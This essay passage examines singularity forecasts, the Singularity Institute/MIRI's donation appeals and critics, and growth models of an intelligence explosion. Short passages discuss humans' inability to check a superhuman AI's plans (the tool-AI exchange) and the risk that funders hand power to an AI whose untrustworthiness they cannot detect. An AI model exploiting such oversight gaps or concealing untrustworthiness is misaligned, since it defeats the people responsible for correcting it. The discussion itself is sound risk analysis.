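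The best-known finding in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions looked no different from those of amateurs, was a mistake. Many writers have repeated it, including Armstrong and Sotala in 2014. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. The column had apparently been read as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Good, Kurzweil, Brooks and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and the amateur group. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

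Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts now differ, and the people who had staked their careers on general AI expected it soonest. Critics may be right to see motivated reasoning here, but selection could also explain the pattern. People who think AI is close have more reason to take up the subject, and a wiki page by AI Impacts adds that optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. Either effect would produce the same table even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased. A donor who hears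 only from people in the field should therefore expect their dates to be too early on average, whatever their motives.

The correction does not affect the original paper's more basic warning. Experts judge best when they get quick feedback, and people who forecast human-level AI had never had any. The published dates were often fifty years apart, so most had to be badly wrong.

### "Apocalyptic AI"

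Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, seriously compares the singularity to a religion, a comparison usually meant only as an insult. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies in which to live there.

He finds all three in the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The alienation comes from having a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and then dies. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death. The new world is cyberspace, which people will enter by copying their minds into machines. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that both men expect to bring back the dead as simulations, and that evolution takes the place of God's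 plan. The law of accelerating returns settles the outcome in advance in Kurzweil's books, as God did in the ancient texts.

Geraci argues that these writers and their readers grew up in a culture where such hopes were familiar. He does not claim that the writers copied the Bible, and most of them reject its God. He compares them with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when companies introduced robots into factories, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share in the Buddha-nature. Robots could have a place in religious life there without offering anyone an escape from the body. If the desire to upload one's mind followed from knowing about computers, one would expect it to be as prominent in Japanese books on robots as in American ones. A single comparison can't establish much, however, and Geraci himself asks for more research on other countries.

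The parallel with apocalyptic religion fits some singularitarians better than others. Kurzweil described his work as a spiritual quest and saw a need for a new religion. Yudkowsky also hoped for a world without death, but he wrote in 2000 that it could never be a promise, and he now expects extinction unless people act. Ancient apocalypses comforted readers with the promise that the faithful would be saved, which his forecast doesn't offer. Kurzweil's forecasts also differ from most prophecy because they are specific enough to be proved wrong, as the one about $1,000 computers was.

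Geraci's most relevant claim for a donor, made in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), is that these promises bring public and private funding to robotics and AI. An Augsburg University course guide, *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*, quotes his explanation that the promises draw on religion for solace and hope, and on science for reasons to think that hope is realistic. It also notes his contrast with the physicist Steven Weinberg, who failed to win funding for a giant particle collider.

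Geraci's article offers several pieces of evidence. Two officials of the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science, organised conferences on enhancing human abilities at which many speakers accepted promises like Kurzweil's. One of the officials, William Sims Bainbridge, helped found a group devoted to making uploading possible. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology programme, and Geraci writes that advocacy by him and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University at a NASA research park, with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. Some 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

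Being consulted by Congress and paid for by Google is good evidence of prestige, but weaker evidence that the religious element brought in the money. Nanotechnology also promised better materials and medicines, and Geraci does not show that Congress would have spent less without the talk of transcending biology. He also concedes that most robotics research in the West does not depend on such promises. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed these promises.

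Singularity University shows how someone can raise money for a future he regards as inevitable. A donation to hasten the singularity seems pointless if it will come on schedule whatever anybody does, but a company may still pay to learn what is coming and prepare for it. The school offered executives ten-day courses on how new technologies would transform their industries in the next five to ten years. Companies could see value in this preparation without believing that their money would affect the date.

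Singularitarians reply that none of this bears on whether the forecast is true. In the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people", Yudkowsky answered. He argued that whether an AI's improvements to itself would build up or peter out depends on facts about computer science, and that escapists would exist in either case.

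This is a sound defence of the intelligence explosion. It helps Kurzweil less, because his dates depend on his judgment at several points, and a reader who can't check that judgment directly has to ask what might have influenced it. Yudkowsky does not defend the dates. He told Horgan that AI is a software problem, so nobody can use Moore's law to predict when it will be solved, and that it makes no sense to extend a graph of progress past the arrival of machines smarter than humans. He also denied that the default outcome is good, and had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had acquired too many incompatible meanings.

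Kurzweil thinks his critics expect slow progress because people get used to the current pace of change and assume it will continue, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. That may well be true of many of them, but it is no better evidence of what will happen in 2045 than their claim that his forecasts are wishful.

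## Donation appeals and their critics, 2006 to 2026

Kurzweil told his audiences that the singularity was coming whatever they did. The Singularity Institute often addressed the same people, because Kurzweil spoke at its conference, the Singularity Summit, which began at Stanford University in 2006. The institute told them that the singularity might go badly unless somebody paid to prevent this.

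### A small institute with a few large donors

The Summit was better at finding supporters than at raising money. An announcement on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist nonprofit, listed late tickets at $685 and described each as a tax-deductible donation, almost all of which would support the institute's research and academic work. But in early 2011 the institute told GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, that the Summit made only a slight profit, so most of the ticket money must have gone on the conference.

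GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, took notes at that meeting. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the previous twelve months. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had given $250,000 of that, or between 36 and 50 percent. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 a year and Anna Salamon, a researcher, $36,000. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had called for two developers to start writing software at a budget of this size. Eleven years later, the staff were writing papers and books on rational thinking, and hoped to assemble a team later to build Friendly AI.

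Thiel was the largest donor to an institute devoted to steering AI, but he was at least as concerned with speeding it up. At the 2009 Summit he asked the audience which of several futures they feared most, and about 30 percent raised their hands for a singularity that takes too long to happen. A blogger for the magazine The New Atlantis reported much laughter and applause, but Thiel was serious. He thought delay was perhaps the most dangerous possibility, and pointed out that American real wages had not risen since 1973.

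Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became the other well-known backer. According to the institute, he spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to its ideas, and became a donor after finding none. But Tallinn also told GiveWell (2011) that AI developers did not necessarily know about the problem, and people who have never thought about it are unlikely to have a rebuttal ready.

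The institute, now MIRI, later found larger donors. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, the Thiel Foundation has given a total of $1.6 million and Tallinn about the same. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5.4 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky used to run, has given by far the most, at $15.9 million.

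### Matching drives

The institute also courted smaller donors with matching drives. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts. The next drive, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (Singularity Institute, 2011), had 19 backers, including a forum character called Clippy who posed as an AI that wanted to maximise the number of paperclips. The appeal offered donors the chance to "double your impact" until 31 August. It also quoted Thiel, who called the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy", meaning that a small amount of money could make a big difference.

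A match doubles the effect of a gift only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something less useful. Two of the summer's backers, Evans and Rick Schwall, have each given the institute more than $570,000 over the years, so they might well have donated anyway.

Readers of LessWrong, the forum on rational thinking that Yudkowsky had founded, gave generously but also argued back. One gave $5,100, the whole balance of a bank account. Another complained about the "artificial sense of urgency" in phrases such as "donate now", but still gave. A third questioned the institute's description of a recent training camp as "wildly successful", asking how anyone outside would know if it had failed.

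The urgency is also hard to reconcile with what the institute said in private. In 2009 Salamon told a prospective donor that the institute was strongly limited by money. But when Karnofsky asked in early 2011 whether substantially more funding would lead to a substantial expansion, the staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more. They were still preparing for a project that might one day cost several million dollars a year. A donor who gave that summer was probably paying for the institute to continue and to build up reserves, which can be a reasonable use of money but is not urgent.

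### Eight lives per dollar

The institute's boldest claim about what a donation achieves came from Salamon, who closed the 2009 Summit with a talk in praise of back-of-the-envelope calculations. She used AI as her example. A forum post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists her inputs:

1. The chance that people eventually build AI, before something else kills them, is 80 percent.
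2. The chance that AI without safeguards would kill everyone is 80 percent.
3. The chance that people manage to build safeguards is 40 percent.
4. The chance that current work makes the difference is 30 percent.

Multiplying them gives the chance that work under way in 2009 would save the world:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.077

On Salamon's inputs, the danger from AI without safeguards is 64 percent, and she estimated that current work would remove 7 percentage points of it. With 7 billion people alive, that comes to 490 million expected lives saved, not counting people not yet born. The New Atlantis (2009) mistook the 7 percent for the chance of the world ending, which is far higher on her inputs.

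She then divided the lives by the effort needed. According to a transcript that a reader posted under the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal, she arrived at "something like 800 lives" for each half-day of work, and the same for each $100 of funding, or eight lives per dollar. Her figures imply that the whole effort would cost about $60 million, or some 1,200 years of one person's work at $50,000 a year.

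In the same year, Salamon offered the figure, as a very crude estimate, to a donor who had $1,000 to give and could not choose between the institute and a foundation that researched ageing. She said $1,000 would buy nearly a month of a research assistant's time, which on her estimate would save 8,000 people. The donor had been giving about six times as much to the ageing research, partly in the hope of still being alive when a friendly AI arrived.

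Raising the first two inputs, which describe the danger, to 100 percent increases the result by only a little over half. The chance that current work makes the difference and the cost of that work matter far more, because nobody knows either to within a factor of a hundred. The table shows the cost of saving one life when only these two change.

| Chance that current work makes the difference | Total cost of $60 million | Total cost of $6 billion |
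|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 cents | $12 |
| 0.3% | $12 | $1,200 |
| 0.003% | $1,200 | $120,000 |

In 2009 GiveWell thought that its best health charity could save a life for under $1,000. Salamon's result is about 8,000 times better, so it could contain quite large errors and still compare favorably. The errors in the bottom row would eliminate that advantage, and she had no data that ruled them out.

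Others who tried the same exercise had similar trouble. The forum post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* supposes that AI poses a 10 percent risk, that 100 good papers would persuade 30 percent of researchers to take safety seriously, and that each paper costs $100,000. Each dollar then reduces the risk by 3 in a billion. The post's author multiplied this by 7 billion people, got a little over two lives per dollar, and immediately distrusted the model because the answer was so large. The correct product is 21, about ten times larger, but the error was easy to miss because no observation could have contradicted either number.

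Economists' estimates based on the value of a life also depend on how effective the spending is. Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If people face that risk within twenty years, this could justify spending 5 percent of national income every year, but Jones says this holds only if the spending is effective enough.

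### Was the figure out of context?

In 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel listed Salamon's figure among the institute's claims, giving it as eight lives saved per dollar donated. Defenders complained that he had omitted her warning, "Don't trust this calculation too much", and her advice to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. They also said she had been estimating the value of work on AI risk in general, not of gifts to one organisation.

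The complaint about the warning is fair, but Salamon went on to say that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". She thought a slower arrival of superintelligence might lower the estimate by a factor of ten. The complaint about the recipient is weaker because, whatever she meant in the talk, she had used the same figure for donations to the institute in writing. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, joined the complaint about context but disagreed that the bargain was robust. Salamon then agreed with him, writing that her estimate of what a donation achieved was still high but lower than in 2009, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

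### Pascal's mugging

Some supporters argued that the numbers didn't need to be right, because so much was at stake that even a minute chance of the institute succeeding was enough to justify donating. Karnofsky replied in 2011 that this was a case of Pascal's mugging.

Yudkowsky had invented the problem in a 2007 post. A stranger demands five dollars from a victim and threatens to use magic powers to kill more people than anyone could count unless she pays. She thinks the threat is almost certainly false. But however small a probability she gives it, the stranger can threaten enough deaths that the expected loss exceeds five dollars. If she always maximizes expected value, anyone willing to make a big enough claim can take all her money. Yudkowsky did not think she should pay. He raised the case as an unsolved problem about how an ideal reasoner, such as an AI, should treat tiny probabilities.

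The institute's staff told Karnofsky that they agreed with him and did not use the argument themselves, though others might use it on their behalf. If Salamon's figures were right, they did not need it. A $1,000 gift would have a slightly better than one-in-a-million chance of saving the world, but the chance would be that small only because the gift was a small share of an effort with a 7 percent chance of success. People accept similar odds when they vote. The mugger's threat is different because it would still be absurd if a million people paid him.

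Critics can reply that the 7 percent has no better basis than the mugger's threat. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a Slate Star Codex blog post, quotes a journalist who called such probabilities "literally just made up". He wrote that a $1,000 gift to MIRI might reduce the risk by 1 in 10¹⁷, or by a number with dozens more zeroes, which would make the gift a poor use of money. But these very small numbers are made up too. If $1,000 reduces the risk by 1 in 10¹⁷, then a billion dollars reduces it by 1 in 100 billion. To be sure of that, someone would have to know that the whole field is almost perfectly useless. A donor can reasonably doubt the 7 percent, but also needs a reason to pick any particular replacement.

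### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally*, a 2011 GiveWell post, Karnofsky proposed that a donor begin with a prior, meaning what she would expect of a charity before seeing its calculation. She should then move towards the calculated figure only as far as the calculation is reliable.

Because the figures here differ so much, it is easiest to work in powers of ten. Suppose she expects a good charity to save one life per $10,000, or 10⁻⁴ lives per dollar, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Salamon's eight lives per dollar is about 10^0.9. Suppose its standard deviation is three powers of ten, which the table above suggests is not harsh. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, she should weight each figure by one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

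(−4 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = −3.5

Her new central estimate is 10^−3.5 lives per dollar, or one life for about $3,200. This makes the institute look three times as good as an ordinary good charity, whereas the calculation taken literally would make it look 80,000 times as good. (A donor who cares about averages should allow for the rare charity that does enormously well. The average is then one life per $300 with the calculation and one per $700 without it, so the comparison changes little.) If Salamon's figure were as reliable as the prior, the central estimate would be one life for about $35.

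This also answers the mugger's argument. If the uncertainty in a claim grows in proportion to its size, a claim that a thousand lives are at stake should move a listener less than a claim that ten are.

One weakness of the method is that the prior can determine the conclusion before anyone looks at the evidence. In the example, the donor initially believes that only about one charity in two million could save eight lives per dollar. She may have based this on charities that hand out medicine and bed nets, none of which was trying to prevent human extinction. If her prior allowed for more extreme cases, the same calculation could change her estimate much more. Still, Karnofsky had good reason to expect estimates of a charity's impact to fall, as they did for diseases that researchers could count. The philosopher Peter Singer said in 2009 that $200 could save a life, and within a few years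 GiveWell's figure for one of its top charities was about $1,600 and rising.

### Reasons to overrate oneself

Some forum critics attributed Salamon's result to her position. One called it a ritual in which she multiplied made-up numbers "to get a self-serving result". In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), the LessWrong user multifoliaterose argued more carefully that people like to believe their work matters, and that Yudkowsky had not guarded enough against this when judging his own. In the discussion, multifoliaterose put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical part in creating Friendly AI below one in a billion. Yudkowsky thought that such an extreme figure discredited the argument. His objection was reasonable, because nobody can judge other people that reliably.

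Belief in the importance of the work explains whatever bias there was better than money does, since capable programmers could earn far more than $36,000 elsewhere in California. A person who believes each half-day of her work saves 800 lives has a great deal to lose by changing her mind. The belief can also justify almost any expense. One staff member defended the institute's salaries by explaining that on lower pay he could not take a taxi to the eye doctor and would spend an hour and a half each way on buses. He wrote that future civilisations would think that profoundly stupid. He is right if the estimate is right, but the reasoning gives staff a personal interest in not revising the estimate downwards.

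### Karnofsky's review of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong. He accepted that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a friendly one would be enormously valuable, but argued that the institute's work would probably not help and that accepting its arguments might even increase the danger. LessWrong members voted the review one of the most popular posts in the forum's history, which suggests they were open to criticism.

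Karnofsky objected that a "Friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous, because even if brilliant theorists had proved the design safe, a mistake in the theory or the software could be fatal once the machine was too powerful to correct. The institute could agree with much of this. Its staff had told him the year before that its mission was to get a friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. It therefore compared the risks of a careful design with those of a careless one rather than with perfect safety, a defence that works only if there are no other choices.

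Karnofsky suggested an alternative, which he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. He thought a far more intelligent program could work the same way, calculating and explaining without acting, and that the institute had neglected this possibility.

Yudkowsky answered this objection in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"*. A driver can tell Google Maps that she wants a short journey and can see whether the route makes sense. A superhuman program asked for a plan to cure cancer would have to search a vast number of plans and rank them by some measure of what is good. Its user couldn't check the top plan if it depended on biology that no human understands. The designers would therefore still have to get the measure right, which is most of the problem of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky added that few AI researchers had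 been proposing such tools, so the institute could hardly have been ignoring an obvious solution.

Yudkowsky was right that a plan can be harmful even if its form is harmless. But giving people time to refuse a plan is still useful, especially while the program is only moderately clever. Customer demand has been a greater difficulty for Karnofsky's suggestion. Companies first sold language models that answer questions, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks, because customers would rather not do every step themselves.

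Karnofsky also thought that the institute's scenario depended on more conditions than its supporters noticed. Its research would matter only if advanced AI came as an agent rather than a tool, if the theory fitted the design people eventually used, and if the builders paid attention to it. If a donor adds these three conditions, each with a 20 percent chance, to Salamon's four, the combined probability falls from 7 percent to less than 0.06 percent, but the cost of saving a life rises only from 12 cents to about $16. Extra conditions therefore don't defeat an expected-value argument unless there are a great many of them or the work may do harm. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser answered that the institute could reduce AI risk in several ways besides designing a Friendly AI, and could do so more efficiently than other groups.

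In the rest of the review, Karnofsky criticised the organisation for weak public arguments, few impressive endorsements, a reluctance to test its abilities on anything with a clear result, an unsupported belief that its staff were unusually rational, and activities that had little to do with its goals. In 2011 he had urged the staff to prove themselves on something harmless and marketable, such as speech recognition. They had replied that publishing useful AI techniques might help someone build an unfriendly AI. This worry was consistent with their views, but it also gave them a reason to avoid a test that could have embarrassed them. A contractor had stolen about $118,000 from the institute in 2009, almost a fifth of that year's income.

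Muehlhauser conceded that Karnofsky was largely right about the institute's past competence, and thought that where Karnofsky was wrong, the institute had failed to explain itself clearly in writing. It had begun to publish a strategic plan and regular progress reports, and it moved its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation. Karnofsky advised donors against giving because he thought that, given the institute's finances at the time, withholding money would probably serve its mission better.

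### What Karnofsky took back

Karnofsky kept talking to the people he had criticised. In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser published by Open Philanthropy (2014), he said he cared about global catastrophes in general and saw little use in sharply distinguishing those that would kill everyone from those that would not. That distinction matters more than anything else on Bostrom's arithmetic, so Karnofsky's growing interest in AI did not come from accepting *Astronomical Waste*.

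In the spring of 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority. That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky explained how he had come to this view. He had once assumed that AI experts had good reasons for ignoring the danger but weren't bothering to give them, and the difference between tools and agents had seemed to him to be one such reason. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard about a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. He found that experts had no decisive rebuttal and that many took the problem seriously. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* also cites surveys in which many researchers gave a substantial chance to machines doing most human jobs within 10 to 40 years.

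He also became more favourable to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, because some of its members had recognised the importance of AI before he did. By then he spent much more of his time among people who shared the worry, which could have changed his mind without any new evidence. But in 2011 he had already identified what evidence was missing, when he told the institute that its arguments might seem unanswered only because the people best placed to answer them were ignoring it. He later found that those people had no answer.

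A donor can accept a funding appeal's claim that the outcome matters and still doubt that the recipient is the right one to fund. Karnofsky's doubts about MIRI lasted longer than his doubts about the cause. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked eight academics to help it judge MIRI's technical research. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other work it might fund. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. A year later it gave MIRI $3.75 million.

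### Spend now or save for the explosion

Donors worried about AI now have far more to give, but some disagree about when to give it. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argued in 2026 that large donors should invest most of their money and wait for the intelligence explosion. In a draft for Forethought, he estimated that such a donor might give away 5 percent of the current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the right figure at 30 to 50 percent.

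MacAskill expects shares in AI companies to rise so steeply that a donor who waits will be able to give much more. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable funding, replies that other donors own the same shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year, which would be half of all funding in the field. If she waits until AI shares have risen tenfold, she will have $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will have become $1 trillion. Her share of the funding will have fallen from 50 percent to 1 percent. If her influence depends on that share, waiting makes sense only if each percentage point of funding does at least 50 times as much good later.

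MacAskill argues that donors might do more good by waiting. Once AI can replace human workers completely, a donor could hire machines to do research that no amount of money can buy today, and could even let an AI she trusts run her foundation. Manifund answers that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems and asking them to solve the problem of controlling AI looks much like letting AI take over, and urges donors to spend while people still have some power. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone will be able to tell a trustworthy AI from an untrustworthy one by then, since a donor who couldn't might hand the money she had saved to an untrustworthy one.

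The two sides are closer on what early money is for. MacAskill thinks the best gifts before the explosion are often those that let donors give more, and more effectively, when it comes. Manifund says this describes most ordinary grants. New organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust, and a tenfold gain on the stock market can't replace those years.

MacAskill sees good funding opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks donors could easily spend more, and points to the $20 billion it expected people to spend on the 2026 American elections. It also suggests, half joking, a gift of $100 million to its own grant-making programme. Manifund distributes donations, so it has an interest in people giving sooner, though that doesn't affect its arithmetic about shares. A donor who saves will still have the money if the intelligence explosion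 comes late or not at all, but if it comes soon, she will need her investments, the law that protects them and her ability to direct them all to survive it.

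## Whether AI research can feed on itself: the debate from 2008 to 2026

A donor who saves for an intelligence explosion, or spends now to prepare for one, assumes that AI research can feed on itself. One of the longest early arguments about that assumption took place in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

### One project or a whole economy

Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that improve one another. It asks investors for millions and plans to keep its best improvements to itself, emerging only when it can more or less take over the world. Hanson asked whether anyone would fund it. The nearest real case he could think of was that of Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped in the 1960s that a team building better tools for its own work would pull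 ahead of everyone else. Engelbart's team built excellent tools but did not pull ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed the brains of the people who used them. An engineer with a better mouse works a little faster but thinks the same way as before, so the feedback is weak. An AI that rewrites its own code improves its ability to make further improvements. He also argued that fairly small changes to the brain had let humans build cities and rockets, while chimpanzees got no share of the gains.

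Hanson expected rapid change. He estimated that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years among farmers, and every 15 years since industry took over. Another jump of similar proportions would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But no single tribe or town had captured the gains from farming or industry, because methods leaked and people traded. He expected improvements in AI to spread through the economy in the same way.

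Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly a huge stock of knowledge, which takes many contributors to assemble. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the design of minds mattered more, and that a small team might find them.

Later evidence has favoured Hanson on this point. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using different combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a millionth of the computation used for a big commercial model, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

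Chalmers's 2010 argument does not settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because each of its premises, from building a machine that matches human abilities to having that machine design a better one, could come true inside one laboratory or across a whole industry. He acknowledged that the sequence might stall because no minds much better than ours are possible, because designers who start at human level cannot reach them, or because each gain leads to a smaller one. He saw little reason to think that the limit of intelligence lies close to the human level, which counts against the first possibility but not the other two. Of the three, economists know how to model only the last, diminishing returns.

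### The condition for acceleration

The usual starting point is a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord shows how to adapt it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *δ* is a constant that measures how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

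Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can. With a fixed stock of computing power *C*, the amount of AI labour is *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Solomonoff made the same move in 1985. Putting *CA* in place of *L*, and dividing both sides by *A* to get the percentage growth rate, gives:

growth rate = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

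If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

The table shows two invented cases. Both start with software whose efficiency doubles in a year, and they differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labour that each doubling supplies | 2 times | 2 times |
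| Extra labour needed to keep up the pace | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
| Time for the first doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time for the fifth | 5 months | 28 months |
| Time for the tenth | under 2 months | 78 months |
| Time for all ten | 4.7 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first case, the equation reaches infinity about eight months later. In the second case, it never does, and progress steadily slows.

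Ord points out that this describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of labour, and not strictly one in intelligence. A thousand times as many researchers of the same ability are not equivalent to one far abler researcher. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But it does not properly represent Good's original claim about machines that design more intelligent machines.

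### Thorstad's objections and a reply

Thorstad expects diminishing returns. Part of his evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Ideas about chips have clearly become harder to find, but the model's result depends on how much harder. Over that period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. If the supply of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, the industry would have had far more of them than it needed. On these figures, β is about a fifth of λ, well inside the range for accelerating growth. Thorstad's evidence therefore supports his premise better than it supports his conclusion. However, it concerns hardware, and nobody has a record as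 long and clean for AI software.

His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Research needs several things at once, and the slowest limits the pace. If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast thinkers would only double its speed.

Thorstad also doubts that people can turn computing power into intelligence at a steady rate. In areas such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The force of this objection depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means odds of about ten to one at any level of play, so a steady rise in a program's rating is an exponential rise in its odds against a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so the same record can look like stagnation or runaway progress.

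*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to critics such as Thorstad, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that doesn't need the steepest growth assumptions of Thorstad's opponents. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and has much better arguments behind it. The second column of the table shows why this is plausible. The ten doublings there take 30 years if the first takes a year. If a large workforce of AI researchers made the first doubling in a month, all ten would take two and a half years, even with progress slowing throughout. People would have very little time to react to the resulting thousandfold improvement, whether or not progress then faded.

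The reply also defends the strong version, using evidence on the pace of machine learning and a new model of when strong growth occurs. The weak version is enough to support funding safety work. It is less useful to a fundraiser who promises superintelligence, because a burst of progress may fade before reaching it.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

Economists have tried to measure the bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model AI research as depending on two inputs, researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. How much a shortage of computing power slows research then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for having fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. If it is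 below 1, the shortage holds back progress because new ideas can't be tested quickly enough.

Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is ½, it less than doubles, and even an infinite number of researchers would only double it.

This changes the condition for an explosion. When σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. When σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find as the software improved. In that case even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion without AI, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

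They estimated σ from how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that responds by buying much more computing power per employee is treating the two as substitutes. Their data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The simplest version of the model gave an estimate of 2.58, which would allow an explosion driven by software alone. A second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. This version gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

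The two estimates conflict because they use different models, not because of sampling error. Even allowing for the uncertainty that Whitfill and Wu report, the first estimate stays above 1 and the second below it. Both models have serious weaknesses. If the first, simpler one were right, accounting for the size of the best AI models should not have changed the estimate, yet it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The second depends on how much computing power the companies use for research, which they keep secret. Whitfill and Wu assumed that this was always a third of what each company used for training, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

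In a post for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would now improve it most. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they achieve. Until somebody does this, claims that a software-driven intelligence explosion is certain, or that a shortage of computing power rules it out, go beyond the evidence.

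Both estimates also hold computing power fixed. If too few experiments are limiting AI research, buying more chips would allow more of them. The pessimistic result is therefore as much a reason to expect a slower, more expensive intelligence explosion as to expect none.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

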